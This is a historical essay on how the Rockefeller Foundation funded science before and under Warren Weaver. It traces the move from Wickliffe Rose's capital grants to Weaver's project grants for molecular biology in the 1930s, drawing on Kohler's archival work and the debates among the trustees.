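# The Rockefeller Foundation's funding of molecular biology under Warren Weaver

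## How the Rockefeller Foundation paid for science before 1932

The Rockefeller Foundation is a private charity that the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller set up in New York in 1913. For about two decades from the early 1930s, its natural sciences division backed one theme, the use of physical and chemical techniques on biological problems. The division's director, the mathematician Warren Weaver, named this field "molecular biology" in 1938. The field flourished, and historians still dispute how much of its success was due to the foundation's money.

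### Who paid for academic science

Before the Second World War, professors in the United States had few sources of research money. Government and industry both spent more on science than the foundations did, but, as the historian Robert Kohler points out in *The Management of Science* (1976), they designed and carried out the work themselves. They affected university science mainly by hiring the people it trained. Federal research was mostly in agriculture, technical standards and geology, according to *Science Spawned by Foundations*, a short history from the science-policy centre CSPO, and drug companies paid mainly for work in their own laboratories. CSPO compares more than $1 million of Rockefeller spending on medical research in 1902 with a federal appropriation of $50,000 in 1904 for the Hygienic Laboratory, the forerunner of today's National Institutes of Health.

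That left the large private foundations, especially Rockefeller and Carnegie, as the main patrons of academic research, which was still a small enterprise. Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research office, estimated that universities and medical schools spent $31 million on research in 1940. *The Endless Frontier*, a later study of what became of Bush's plans for science, converts this to $513 million in 2013 dollars and counts only ten to fifteen top research universities in the country then. By comparison, the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1929* (1929) gives an income of $14.1 million for that year. Only part of this went to natural science, but even a modest share, if spent on one area of biology, could be most of that area's outside funding.

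### "Make the peaks higher"

Until 1928 the Rockefeller family's money reached science through several separate boards. The General Education Board, founded in 1903, worked to reform American colleges. The International Education Board, founded in 1923, did similar work abroad. Wickliffe Rose ran both from 1923. He was a former philosophy professor who had made his name in a campaign against hookworm in the southern states, and he now developed a passion for the physical sciences. His policy was to "make the peaks higher" by giving to the strongest institutions. He expected them to serve as models for their regions, and ordinary competition to improve or eliminate the rest.

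Rose made capital grants, which are funds for buildings or endowment that the receiving institution controls. He toured laboratories, picked out eminent scientists and supported the departments or institutes around them. The university then put up the building or invested the endowment, and its scientists decided what to study. Kohler stresses in *A Policy for the Advancement of Science* (1978) that Rose deliberately avoided selecting research projects and later deplored the practice as interference with scientific genius.

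The Foundation also had political reasons for restraint. Its early venture into industrial relations had ended badly when a federal commission investigated the Foundation after a violent strike at the Colorado Fuel and Iron Company, in which the Rockefellers held an interest. Its trustees feared the charge that a rich family was dictating the course of science. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Rockefeller Foundation Contributions to Physics Research*, they also felt that neither they nor their officers knew enough science to evaluate research proposals. In 1916 the Foundation turned down a committee of American scientists that wanted $50,000 to distribute as individual research grants. Three years later it compromised by paying for postgraduate fellowships and letting the National Research Council, a body of professors, industrial scientists and government representatives, pick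 the fellows. It funded six fellowships in physics and seven in chemistry in the first year, and more than a thousand over thirty years.

The sums were very large for the time. Kohler puts Rockefeller spending on the natural and medical sciences between 1913 and 1933 at $45 million, nearly all of it for buildings and endowment. The parts he lists add up to about $56 million, so the total is best taken as approximate. The General Education Board put $12.2 million into the natural sciences in the United States. It earmarked 1.1 per cent of this for research itself, and 98 per cent went to nine institutions. The International Education Board gave $16 million, 1.6 per cent of it directly to research. Two institutions received 98 per cent of what it spent inside the United States.

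The Rockefeller Archive Center lists grants of $2.5 million each to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the University of Chicago, $2 million to Princeton and $1 million to Vanderbilt. According to the center's *The International Education Board*, Caltech also received that board's largest appropriation, for the telescope on Mount Palomar. In Europe, Niels Bohr used a much smaller grant of $40,000 to enlarge his institute for theoretical physics in Copenhagen, where 25 of the board's fellows later studied.

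New buildings and a stream of young fellows, among them the chemist Linus Pauling, together turned Caltech from a small engineering school into a leading centre of quantum physics within a decade. This is probably the best evidence that Rose's policy worked. It also makes the effect of Weaver's grants in the 1930s harder to judge, because laboratories he supported had already grown strong on Rockefeller money.

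### The reorganisation of 1928

By the mid-1920s the policy was becoming less effective because universities had grown too rich for a fixed endowment to change them much. Eight private universities held endowments of between $20 million and $69 million, with Columbia, Harvard and Chicago at the top, and the largest state universities received yearly appropriations equal to the income on $100 million to $200 million. Student numbers were rising, graduates had begun to give generously to science, and research cost more every year, partly because the foundations had insisted on high standards. A gift that would have transformed a college in 1905 now made little difference to a university. Raymond Fosdick, a trustee and John D. Rockefeller Jr.'s chief counsel, wrote to Rockefeller in 1927 that the boards' funds had become "relatively insignificant" beside the money in higher education. Fosdick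 thought the boards could still affect the quality of higher education if they spent on something narrower.

The boards also interfered with one another's work. Edwin Embree, a Foundation officer who ran a short-lived programme in human biology, recalled visiting Cambridge University in the summer of 1926 to discuss the biological sciences. Two men from the International Education Board were there that summer to discuss medicine and the natural sciences, and a third Rockefeller body, the Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial, had a representative on the Cambridge staff for the social sciences.

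Fosdick spent much of 1927 trying to merge the boards and divide their work by level of education, with one board responsible for schools and colleges and another for graduate work. Every version separated research from related work. In October he decided to divide the work by function instead. The General Education Board would spread knowledge, and the Rockefeller Foundation would advance it. The new Foundation began work on 3 January 1929, with directors for the natural sciences, medical sciences, social sciences and humanities, and a separate division for public health. In *A Review for 1928* (1929), the Foundation's president, George Vincent, valued its combined resources at more than $203 million, of which it had already promised $35 million. He also noted that the Rockefeller boards had by then appropriated $225 million of capital in addition to all their income. Kohler puts the new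 Foundation's endowment at $225 million and its annual income at $8 million, though that income looks low beside the $14.1 million of 1929.

Kohler argues that the trustees chose to fund research by individual professors because they saw a gap. Industry supported physics, chemistry and engineering, the Department of Agriculture supported the farm sciences, and public health was becoming a duty of government, but no large patron paid for the investigations of university scientists. The argument is plausible, but Kohler infers it from what the trustees did. He found no survey of other patrons in their papers and no explicit statement of this reasoning.

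Rose and his chief rival inside the boards, the educational reformer Abraham Flexner, both opposed the change and retired in 1928. The remaining trustees were uneasy. That October they instructed their officers to avoid grandiose plans but also to take the initiative in proposing research.

The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1934* (1934) describes the 1929 policy as assisting the advancement of knowledge "without particular limitation", which gave officers very little guidance. The natural sciences division was led by a mathematical physicist, then by two acting directors from medical education, and then by a plant physiologist who favoured forestry and left within a year. In October 1930, a two-day staff conference debated whether to support training or research, institutions or departments, and leading centres or worthy individuals anywhere. Staff agreed only that the National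 Research Council fellowships should continue.

The division that Weaver took over in 1932 had kept to its old pattern of spending. Of the $11.9 million it spent on the natural sciences between 1929 and 1932, Kohler counts $7.98 million, or 67 per cent, as capital. Another $1.86 million went to the fellowships and $1.63 million to research, most of it in lump sums that universities divided as they chose. Grants to individuals for their own research came to $368,000, about 3 per cent of the total, and went mainly to Europeans whom Rose's network had found. Marine biology and oceanography received 26.5 per cent, the rest of biology 10.5 per cent, and eight other fields shared the remainder.

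### Concentration, takeoff and increasing returns

A funder can concentrate its giving by field, with most of the money going to one subject; by laboratory, with most going to a few institutions or research groups, whatever they study; or by technique, with most going to a few methods or instruments, whoever uses them. On the figures above, Rose's boards concentrated by laboratory about as heavily as a funder can. They spread their money much more widely by field, across physics, chemistry, mathematics, astronomy and biology, and had no policy on technique, since the recipients chose their own methods. What came next was therefore not simply a move from scattered to concentrated giving. If Weaver's programme did something new, it must have been in field and technique, and in who did the choosing.

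The claim that Weaver's programme made molecular biology "take off" needs similar care. A field takes off when it begins to grow without its first patron. One can date this by when major discoveries keep coming from people the patron no longer supports, or by when departments, journals and posts carry the field's name and draw on other budgets. These dates may be years apart. The structure of DNA was discovered in 1953, but molecular biology had its own institutes and journal only from about 1960, after the Foundation had largely moved on.

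Neither date shows what difference the Foundation's money made, which depends on what would have happened without it. The United States had no other funder of similar size, which suggests that many American projects would have gone unfunded or started later. Britain had its Medical Research Council and Germany had the Notgemeinschaft, an emergency fund for science, so the same grant may have mattered more in Pasadena than in Cambridge or Berlin. Scientists might also have turned to physical methods in biology regardless of who funded them.

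Whether concentration was wise depends partly on increasing returns, which occur when each further dollar achieves more than the last, up to some level of funding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory gets one useful result from its first $10,000, two more from its second and six more from its third, because it can then afford an instrument. One laboratory with $30,000 produces nine results, while three with $10,000 each produce three in total. Now suppose that a fourth $10,000 adds only two results, a fifth adds one and a sixth adds none. A funder with $60,000 should then equip two laboratories, for eighteen results, since a single laboratory with all the money would produce twelve. Increasing returns therefore justify concentration only up to a threshold, beyond which dividing the money achieves more. Rose instead argued for funding the strongest universities because he expected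 weaker ones to imitate them, which could work even where returns to each university were falling.

### Biology around 1930

Biologists in 1930 knew a good deal about genes but almost nothing about what they were made of. By breeding fruit flies, the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students had shown that genes sit in a fixed order along the chromosomes, and they could map the positions without knowing the chemistry. Chromosomes contain both protein and deoxyribonucleic acid (DNA). Most researchers favoured protein as the genetic material, because proteins are built from some twenty kinds of amino acid and vary enormously, whereas DNA has only four kinds of subunit and seemed too monotonous to carry much information. Nobody had worked out the detailed structure of a protein, and many biologists and physicians still hoped to explain the special properties of living matter through the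 chemistry of colloids, which are suspensions of fine particles in a fluid.

Many scientists already wanted to apply physics and chemistry to biology. Morgan's school expected the next major advance in genetics to be a chemical understanding of the gene, embryologists were looking for the substance that organises the early embryo, and the study of hormones was moving from the clinic into the chemical laboratory. Bohr and the younger physicists Max Delbrück and Pascual Jordan were predicting a quantum revolution in biology. Kohler concludes that Weaver's conception was not new, which weakens any claim that the Foundation supplied the idea, though it may still have supplied the means. Working biologists had long held up physical and chemical methods as an ideal, and they knew how hard it was to use them in research.

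## How the programme was narrowed to one theme, 1932–1934

### Mason's choice of Weaver

Max Mason, a mathematical physicist, had directed the natural sciences division before he became president of the Foundation in 1930, and he wanted another physical scientist to run it. In September 1930 he appointed the plant physiologist Herman Spoehr. As early as April 1931, according to his diary as cited by Kohler, Mason was consulting scientists at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about a new director (Kohler gives April 1932, evidently a slip). Spoehr resigned in August 1931. The chemist Arthur Lamb was interested in the post but would not give up research. That autumn Mason invited his former student Warren Weaver to New York.

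Weaver was 37 and chairman of mathematics at the University of Wisconsin. He had degrees in mathematics and civil engineering, and had written a textbook on electromagnetism with Mason that many physics students used. *Warren Weaver* (Rees, 1987), a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, describes him as a successful teacher who thought most of his own papers routine. Weaver later wrote that he lacked the "strange and wonderful creative spark" of a good researcher and had gone about as far as he was likely to go as a mathematics professor. He did think well of a 1924 paper he wrote with Mason, which turned out to contain the basic theory of the high-speed centrifuge, a machine that separates large molecules by spinning them in solution. His programme later helped pay for several of these machines.

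Mason and Weaver had often talked about what physicists and their instruments might do for biology, and Weaver complained that the biological literature was short of good ideas. In New York he told the trustees that the most striking progress in science would soon come in biology, and he urged them to support quantitative biology over the long term. He also insisted that he was the wrong man to lead such a programme because he had no training as a biologist. The trustees still elected him in January 1932. Kohler thinks Mason and the trustees wanted to hear exactly this message about biology, so they probably settled the programme's general direction when they chose its director.

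Kohler also reports that Weaver was conservative in physics and thought the new quantum mechanics was a passing fad. American universities had largely accepted it by 1932. Weaver may therefore have found biology a more attractive place to use his methods than the newest physics.

Some popular histories put Weaver at the Foundation too early. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of American donors, has published one account in which he heads the division from 1928 and another that gives the correct year, 1932. In 1928 Weaver became chairman of his department in Wisconsin, and Mason took charge of the natural sciences in New York. The earlier date would wrongly make Weaver responsible for the division's heavy spending on buildings and endowment between 1929 and 1932.

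### Why he chose biology

Weaver explained his reasoning in a long essay for the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report, 1958*, which has a chapter called "The 1933 Decision". Until about 1900, he wrote, physicists made progress mainly by studying two quantities at a time, such as the pressure and volume of a gas. They then learned to use statistics on systems with billions of variables. A physicist can't follow one ball among millions colliding on an enormous billiard table, but can calculate how many hit a stretch of the rail each second, because the disorderly motions average out.

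Neither method works well on a living thing. Many quantities vary at once and depend on one another, so an average leaves out the organisation that matters. The parts are also hard to study separately. A heart removed from an animal allows far fewer useful experiments than a spring removed from a watch. Weaver used the term "organized complexity" for such problems. He expected physics to keep advancing without extra help, and concluded that a foundation's money would make more difference in biology.

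This counterfactual argument is a good one for a funder to make, but it is weak evidence of what Weaver thought in 1932. He adapted the passage from a chapter he had published in 1947, and one of his examples, how DNA reproduces itself, dates from five years after the discovery of the double helix. The argument is also slightly at odds with a programme that paid for many ways of isolating and measuring single kinds of molecule. In a memorandum that the trustees considered early in 1933, Weaver argued more simply that people understood and controlled inanimate forces much better than living ones. The Rockefeller boards had contributed to the imbalance. Of the money they had assigned to particular scientific fields before 1932, the physical sciences had received nearly four times as much as biology.

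Weaver's lack of biological training also helped him. Kohler argues that a biologist would have thought first of strengthening a discipline such as genetics or embryology, whereas Weaver thought of problems and the techniques that might solve them. Several trustees distrusted academic boundaries too. One had asked in 1930 whether it was time to forget names such as physics, chemistry and bacteriology and mix the disciplines together.

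### The proposal of autumn 1932

Weaver's first detailed plan was broad, with four major areas and three minor ones. He had about $2 million a year to spend. Applying physical science to biology was meant to contribute to a new "science of man", especially of human mentality and temperament. He justified the earth sciences as the study of man's physical environment, and mathematics as a tool for all the sciences. Mason and the trustees removed most of these areas within about two years.

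| Area proposed in 1932 | Rank | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, physics and chemistry of vital processes | Major | Mason kept it, and it became the programme |
| Genetic biology | Major | Mason kept it as part of vital processes |
| Mathematics, physics and chemistry of the earth and atmosphere | Major | Mason kept it but thought it marginal; the trustees ended it in 1934 after a few small grants |
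| Quantitative psychology | Major | Mason cut it |
| Structure of matter | Minor | Mason cut it |
| Physical and colloid chemistry | Minor | Mason cut it |
| Probability and statistics | Minor | Mason cut it |

Mason also ruled that, within what remained, officers could no longer support a project simply because it was interesting in itself, but only if it bore directly on the programme.

Kohler attributes much of this focus to the Depression. The yield on the Foundation's securities fell from 6.59 per cent of their book value in 1929 to 4.21 per cent in 1933. Their market price had fallen as well, so the Foundation could not sensibly sell capital to make up the difference. It also still had to pay for commitments from the 1920s, and those payments were due to peak in 1934 and 1935. In Kohler's view, the shortage forced Weaver to give up earth science, colloid chemistry and other subjects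 that would probably have been diversions, and left him with a coherent programme that he had not designed.

Weaver intended to concentrate grants by field. In the programme statement of 1933 he warned that funds would "lose significance through scattering", and he proposed that the field of research should now count for more in choosing grants than the eminence of the scientist or university. But his list of fields ran from galaxies to psychology and would have admitted a large part of natural science. Mason shortened the list, and his rule about relevance suggests that he would have cut some of it even when money was plentiful. Kohler cannot separate the effect of Mason's judgement from that of the pressure on the budget, and perhaps nobody can. He reports that when the money returned after 1936, the surviving areas and closely related ones grew fastest, so by then the officers were keeping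 to the narrower programme by choice.

In his 1958 essay for the Rockefeller Foundation, Weaver presents this history as one decision that followed from the state of science. His chapter on 1933 leaves out the Depression, Mason's cuts and the original plans for psychology and earth science. He also writes that the trustees "never imposed any rigid or self-limiting program", which is hard to reconcile with their ending one of his fields. He quotes with some pride a 1932 memorandum on the need to develop science in "relatively backward regions" such as China and southeastern Europe, but omits that the trustees abolished grants to scientifically backward institutions in 1934, which Kohler found in their papers. Weaver was writing a retrospective for the Foundation in the year before he retired, and Kohler's archival account is the better guide to what happened in these two years. Weaver and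 Kohler agree that the main idea, using physical methods on living matter, was there from the start.

### Sharing "psychobiology" with the medical division

Mason's cuts unintentionally left Weaver's programme overlapping almost everywhere with Alan Gregg's. Gregg directed the medical sciences division and was building a programme in psychiatry and the study of the nervous system. Weaver had meant "vital processes" to link Gregg's work with his own much wider programme, but after the cuts it was nearly all he had left. He had also lost the fields he knew best, and at first he relied heavily on Gregg's experience.

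In December 1933 Weaver and Gregg presented their programmes to the trustees as a single unit. It covered psychiatry, nerve physiology, hormones and enzymes, vitamins, the biology of sex, the effects of radiation, embryology, genetics, cell physiology, biophysics and biochemistry. Kohler calls the joint enterprise "psychobiology". They divided it by how ready each science was for use. Gregg took work relevant to medicine or psychiatry, while Weaver took subjects that needed more basic research before doctors could apply them.

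The arrangement protected Weaver. The trustees wanted useful science rather than research for its own sake, but they accepted that a science might have to mature before anyone could use it. Weaver could therefore fund basic biochemistry as the first stage of a programme that would end in the treatment of mental illness. Kohler doubts that Weaver could have obtained money for the physical sciences on their own in 1933 or 1934, and the early end of earth science suggests that Kohler is right. Without Gregg, the research that Weaver later called molecular biology might have lost its funding before it produced results.

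Public opinion made this kind of justification necessary. During the boom of the 1920s, physical science was popular as a source of industrial progress. In the slump, people blamed it for unemployment, and some talked of a moratorium on research until society had caught up with its machines. Weaver and Mason answered that the remedy was more science, but of a different kind, directed at human beings.

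Weaver took this argument furthest in a progress report to the trustees dated 14 February 1934. He described a world that man had "neither the wits to manage nor the nerves to endure", and said one was tempted to hold the physical sciences partly responsible. He then turned to what a new biology and psychology might achieve, asking whether genetics could become sound enough for people to hope to "breed, in the future, superior men", and whether science could bring sex under rational control, find a therapy for glandular disorders and solve the mysteries of the vitamins. He hoped psychology would become a tool for everyone's daily use, and that men might learn enough about their own vital processes to "rationalize human behavior". He wrote that many of the techniques already existed but that direction and support were lacking, and that the Foundation had a unique chance to supply them.

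It is hard to know how literally to take this. Weaver was asking anxious men for money, and large promises about human welfare were likely to help. But he was not alone in using such language. In its report for 1933, the Rockefeller Foundation (1933) announced that it had selected the parts of each field that bore on human behaviour, "with the aim of control through understanding". The historian Lily Kay later read the programme as a project of social control, and made this aim central to her argument. At the time, Weaver's allies worried mainly that he was promising too much.

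### The appraisal of 1934

The trustees approved the programmes of December 1933 without obvious controversy, but at the same meeting they appointed a committee to consider whether the Foundation needed new directions. Raymond Fosdick, who had designed the 1928 reorganisation, chaired it. The two other members did little, and Fosdick conceived and wrote the report himself. He was in effect judging his own policy, and Kohler found no sign that he ever considered giving up research or closing a division.

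Ernest Hopkins, a trustee, told Fosdick that the Foundation had put too much into "remote futures" and ignored the present, so that civilisation might never reach the future. He wanted to spend a large share of the available money on the study of crime.

Fosdick set up a subcommittee to give scientific advice on Weaver's programme. Mason nominated academic biologists, but Fosdick chose Simon Flexner as chairman. Flexner was the director of the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research and the brother of Abraham Flexner, who had opposed the reorganisation. Kohler suspects that Fosdick picked Simon Flexner because he was unsympathetic. The institute had its own endowment, and Simon Flexner let its department heads study whatever they liked.

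Flexner objected first that a plan backed by so much money would distort science by closing off some areas and tempting researchers into others for the grants, whatever their real interests. He doubted that the officers or the scientists could remain neutral when the Foundation was so powerful. He also denied that Weaver had a programme at all, because physical and chemical methods were general tools that any biologist might use on any question. He thought Mason was wrong to present their use as a significant innovation. Finally, he found it "anomalous" that mathematicians and physicists should have such influence over research in biology and medicine. Asked how he would have voted as a trustee, he replied that he would have approved only parts of the programme, since some projects seemed to have been framed to fit the Foundation's scheme and not because they were feasible.

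Flexner was right that the idea was not new, but that does not rule out building a programme around tools. If biologists lack the money for an expensive instrument, or the training to use it, a funder that concentrates on techniques may help many lines of research at once. Flexner's warning about incentives was more serious, and nobody in the debate really refuted it.

Henry Dakin, who ran a private laboratory in physiological chemistry, opposed planning of any kind and asked for "less plan" and "more scientific opportunism". He believed that good problems arise from a scientist's own interests, and he complained that research was becoming a competitive struggle for tangible results, like a business. Weaver had made some allowance for this in the 1933 statement, where he conceded that nobody was wise enough to specify every desirable feature of a programme and reserved a small part of the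 budget for "unpredictable but unquestionable opportunities". But the officers would decide which opportunities were unquestionable, so the allowance fell far short of what Dakin wanted.

William Howell, a retired professor of physiology from Johns Hopkins University, shared the fear that favoured programmes would damage the independence of science. But he also distrusted scientific fashion, and thought the Foundation had relied on it too much. He proposed that the Foundation set some long-range goals and endow a few strong academic institutions to provide leadership. This was close to what Wickliffe Rose had done in the 1920s, but it was impractical because endowments needed more capital than the Foundation could spare in 1934.

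The subcommittee reached no clear conclusion, so Fosdick asked for an informal opinion from David Edsall, a trustee and the dean of Harvard Medical School. Edsall had consistently supported Weaver. He expected physical science to produce as many important advances in biology and medicine over the next generation as the more rigorous sciences had in the last. But he found Mason's and Weaver's claims too optimistic, and he remained sceptical after consulting colleagues. He predicted a "slow, painstaking accumulation of knowledge" that might be of profound importance in a few decades, and he doubted that any major problem would be solved quickly. He thought the Foundation should support promising projects, even expensive or risky ones, but not rush into a comprehensive plan in the hope that money alone would produce results.

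Edsall was probably thinking of hormones and the biology of sex. Chemists had isolated the sex hormones in the early 1930s, drug companies had rushed to sell them, and newspapers had reported miraculous cures. By the middle of the decade a backlash was beginning. His forecast also proved right for the programme as a whole, since nineteen years passed before James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA, and the medical uses took longer still.

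### Fosdick's decision

Fosdick told a fellow member of the committee that he had got very little from the scientists' reports, apart from a general feeling that the programme was good if properly limited. He regarded the rest as old quarrels, between universities and research institutes and between planning and laissez-faire, that the reorganisation of 1928 had settled. This was a poor answer to Flexner, because the trustees' decision in 1928 to support research in universities could not show whether professors would bend their work to suit a funder.

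Fosdick admitted the danger more openly in the December 1934 report itself. He wrote that if a foundation announces an interest in anthropology or astronomy, there will be "plenty of institutions that will develop a zeal" for it, and that even well-meaning trustees may choose badly. He offered critical judgement, common sense, wide understanding and "eternal vigilance" as safeguards, but no outside check, such as a panel of scientists with power to reject a grant.

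He did try to restrain the claims. In March 1934 he had invited Weaver to his home and warned him against pressing his programme on the trustees too zealously, worried that some of the projects were "bizarre" or "esoteric". In the report he urged the officers to proceed tentatively and to stay sceptical of the whole programme as well as its parts. He also wanted the Foundation to do more to spread and apply knowledge, and his draft stated that it would not promote research as an end in itself. The version that passed left that statement out. Kohler calls the outcome a victory for Edsall's policy of stricter selection over Flexner's policy of less management.

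The economies that came with the report gave the officers more power, even though they had less to spend. The trustees barred budget increases and large projects, and told the officers to wind up the older general programmes as quickly as the Foundation's obligations and dignity allowed. They reduced fellowships outside the special programmes, including the National Research Council's fellowships in mathematics, physical science and medicine. They abolished the lump sums that universities had divided among their own researchers, and told the officers to make full use of small grants for individual research within the chosen fields.

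Most of these cuts fell on money that universities and the National Research Council had been distributing. With those channels closed or reduced, Weaver and his staff chose the projects for a larger share of the remaining budget. The cuts were meant to save money, but they also removed much of the restraint that the Foundation had earlier built into its giving.

The trustees also urged Weaver to rename the programme, which he had called "vital processes", and it became "experimental biology". In his 1958 essay for the Rockefeller Foundation, he says that the first name had proved confusing and does not mention the trustees. The Rockefeller Archive Center gives the original name as "vital essences", but Weaver and Kohler both have "vital processes". Weaver took the appraisal as permission to concentrate further on basic biology, and by 1935 he was moving away from the joint programme with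 Gregg.

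## How Weaver chose projects and people, 1934–1938

### Why the project grant won

Weaver's staff spent much of their first few years debating how to give money away. They could pay for fellowships, which committees of experts awarded to train young scientists, or make grants-in-aid of $100 to $1,000, which mainly helped former fellows in their first jobs. They could also keep to the older capital grants and the lump sums, or "fluid" funds, that universities divided themselves. Another option was the project grant, which went to named scientists, often from different disciplines, for planned work that usually applied a physical technique to a biological problem.

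According to Kohler, Weaver at first hoped to rely on grants to institutions, combined with the other forms. Such grants needed few expert staff because someone else chose the recipients, but this also left the officers with no direct control. Grants-in-aid were awkward to administer. The financial crisis of 1933 and 1934 forced Weaver to suspend both the institutional grants and the scattered small ones. That left medium-sized project grants, which he had considered a provisional compromise but which quickly became his favourite kind of grant.

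Weaver still wanted to make capital grants in exceptional cases. He pressed for one to the institute of organic chemistry at Göttingen, for example, because its weakness was holding back Foundation projects elsewhere in the university. But capital had become a small part of what universities received from the Foundation. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1935* (1935) lists $2.2 million to universities for research programmes and $150,000 for land and buildings. These figures cover all divisions and include payments on older promises.

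The project grant also suited the trustees. They disliked scattered giving but had barred large projects, and a grant of a few thousand dollars a year avoided both. It let biologists and chemists work together without reforming a department, and the university paid the overheads. Above all, each grant funded one specified piece of research, so Weaver could choose the work carefully and often influence its content.

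A later grant to the University of Rochester shows how much the Foundation could support when the expensive equipment was already in place. The university's physicists had a cyclotron, a machine that can make atoms radioactive so that researchers can trace them through the body, and used it for nuclear research. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1938* (1938), a grant of $35,000 over three years paid for the extra assistants and supplies needed to run the machine at night for biologists and doctors. Seven other departments used the radioactive atoms.

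By the end of 1934 Weaver had chosen 39 projects. Sixteen were in biochemistry and biophysics, ten in physiology and embryology, seven in endocrinology (the study of hormones) and nutrition, and six in genetics. Thirty-one were in the United States and eight in Europe. Six of the European projects were in biochemistry. Kohler puts project grants at about $6,700 a year, usually for three years. At that rate the 39 projects cost about $261,000 a year, or 13 per cent of the roughly $2 million available to Weaver. Caltech had earlier received $2.5 million from Rockefeller sources, enough to fund all 39 projects for more than nine years.

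The average is rough, and the earliest projects were probably larger than most of those that followed. Kohler gives a combined budget of $185,000 for the first five projects, which the division had approved by the end of 1933. Even if that money had to last three years, it averaged about $12,300 a year per project.

Even so, Weaver made many modest awards. He concentrated them by technique and to some extent by field, but much less by laboratory than Rose had. He worried about scattering money, and a small grant can easily fall short of what a laboratory needs to achieve anything. But a few thousand dollars a year could be enough to set a chemist to work on a biological problem, because the universities already had buildings, staff and often instruments, some of them bought with Rockefeller money in the 1920s.

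### From visit to grant

Weaver had to judge work in eight disciplines. At first he did not know whose opinion to trust, so he relied on the National Research Council's committees and fellowship boards. As he grew more confident, he and his staff looked for applicants themselves. When he considered six more Council committees, in subjects such as endocrinology and genetics, he intended them only to survey their fields and suggest promising people. Two existing committees, on sex research and on the effects of radiation, continued to run their own areas, but those areas became a steadily smaller part of the programme.

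The officers travelled often. In 1938 they were Weaver, his associate director Frank Blair Hanson, and two assistant directors, Harry Miller and W. E. Tisdale. According to a much later Rockefeller Foundation account, written to teach other funders about building networks, the team made 531 visits to 312 laboratories across America and 17 European countries in its first three years, or more than three visits a week.

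Foundation officers wrote up their visits in diaries. Weaver kept one on a European tour from 3 May to 13 June 1933, and also used it to record the political situation in Germany. He returned to Europe for most of May 1935. He arranged his 1937 diary by interview and visit (Weaver, 1937). These notes served much the same purpose as referees' reports do for a modern funder, except that the people who wrote them also chose the grants.

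A scientist's suggestion could be enough to start a project. Maize Genetics Cooperation (1934), a group based at Cornell University that circulated news of maize genes among researchers, announced a five-year grant that September and thanked a colleague named Brink for proposing it to the Foundation. The group had sent out its first call for news only the previous autumn.

Once a project looked promising, Weaver discussed it with the applicant and could steer it towards his programme. It then went to the trustees. In 1935 the full board met twice and its executive committee, which Mason chaired and which included Fosdick and Edsall, met eight times. The trustees could refuse a grant, but Kohler found that they received little explanation in advance and had no way to tell whether the officers had brought them the best proposals. Many had experience in law or business, which had been more useful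 when the Foundation mostly made decisions about institutions and public health.

No panel of scientists compared the applications. Kohler points out that the heads of the later federal science agencies had similar powers in theory, but peer review and much larger budgets limited their discretion. Weaver could back people whom an established discipline might have turned down, but he could also make mistakes that a panel might have caught. The research he supported in the early years included work on an alleged "mitogenic radiation" from dividing cells.

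### Pauling turns to haemoglobin

Linus Pauling's grant is a well-documented example of Weaver steering an applicant. Around 1930, under Mason, the Foundation gave Pauling money for X-ray crystallography, which determines the arrangement of atoms in a crystal from how it scatters X-rays. Mason thought the technique might in time be useful in biology. According to Oregon State University's *Pauling's Great Years of Achievement in Structural Chemistry, Part 2 (1933-1935)*, Pauling applied in autumn 1933 for three years of support for experiments and theory on the electronic structure of molecules. The proposed work was chemistry and was hard to present as research on vital processes.

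Pauling seems to have received a shorter grant than he wanted, because on 25 September he told Weaver that he would apply for another year (*Letter from Linus Pauling to Warren Weaver*, 1934). On 22 November he reported his group's results in detail (*Letter from Linus Pauling to the Rockefeller Foundation*, 1934). The next day Weaver told him to expect a new grant of $10,000 for one year, for work on problems of biological significance (*Letter from Warren Weaver to Linus Pauling*, 1934).

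Weaver's letter arrived on 26 November, and Pauling (1934) answered the same day with an application for $10,000 a year for three years. He now proposed to study haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. He argued that the problem was too difficult to test his methods properly in one year, but he was confident that three years would produce valuable information about the protein's structure and how it takes up oxygen. He was "anxious to begin applying our structural ideas" to biological problems. Caltech's trustees had promised another $5,000 a year, and Robert Millikan, the head of the institute, was writing to Weaver separately. Pauling had also just met Hanson and hoped to see both officers in New York in April.

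By the end of December, the Foundation's executive committee had approved the full three years, beginning in July 1935. In late January, Pauling had still not started on haemoglobin because he was having trouble obtaining pure material.

Weaver told Pauling what the money was for, and Pauling chose a subject that fitted, haemoglobin, without having to be ordered to. It is hard to tell whether this was the distortion that Simon Flexner had warned Fosdick about only four days before Weaver's letter. Pauling sounded enthusiastic, but that is usual among applicants. His interest in haemoglobin dates from 1934, when he was negotiating for the money, so the Foundation probably had some influence on the change.

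### Which fields to support

Weaver thought of grants as investments. In Kohler's summary, the ideal field had already had some success and still had great potential. It should not need a large outlay before producing anything, or be so well funded that more money would bring diminishing returns.

Weaver considered experimental embryology a small, healthy field that needed no special help. He expected chemical and X-ray analysis of developing embryos to produce important advances eventually, but not soon, so he was content to leave the field small. Nutrition was growing quickly and mattered a great deal to the public, but government agencies and drug companies were already paying for it, so Weaver funded only the biochemistry of vitamins. In nutrition, at least, he was clearly considering what would happen without the Foundation's money.

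Biophysics was a harder case because it was so close to Weaver's own idea of what biology should become. It had no agreed set of problems, recognised academic standing or outstanding investigators. In October 1938 Weaver called it "for the most part an orphan subject". He wrote that able young physicists hesitated to enter it because it did not offer "a reasonable chance for a permanent job". To build it up, the Foundation would have had to endow professorships, construct laboratories and train recruits, which it was unwilling to do.

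Lack of money can't have been the only reason for this. In the same year the Foundation gave the University of Chicago $1.5 million to endow biological research, on the grounds that its programme had proved its quality over several years of support. Weaver's remarks on biophysics come from a memorandum advising a new foundation on what to fund, and he recommended the subject to donors who had faith and patience.

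Weaver preferred fields where new techniques were almost certain to bring results quickly. This was prudent because his trustees wanted to see what they had paid for, but it left the most neglected subject to other funders. A funder who took increasing returns seriously might have chosen that subject instead. Small donors cannot help a field that needs a large sum before it can produce anything, and a rich foundation is one of the few patrons that can.

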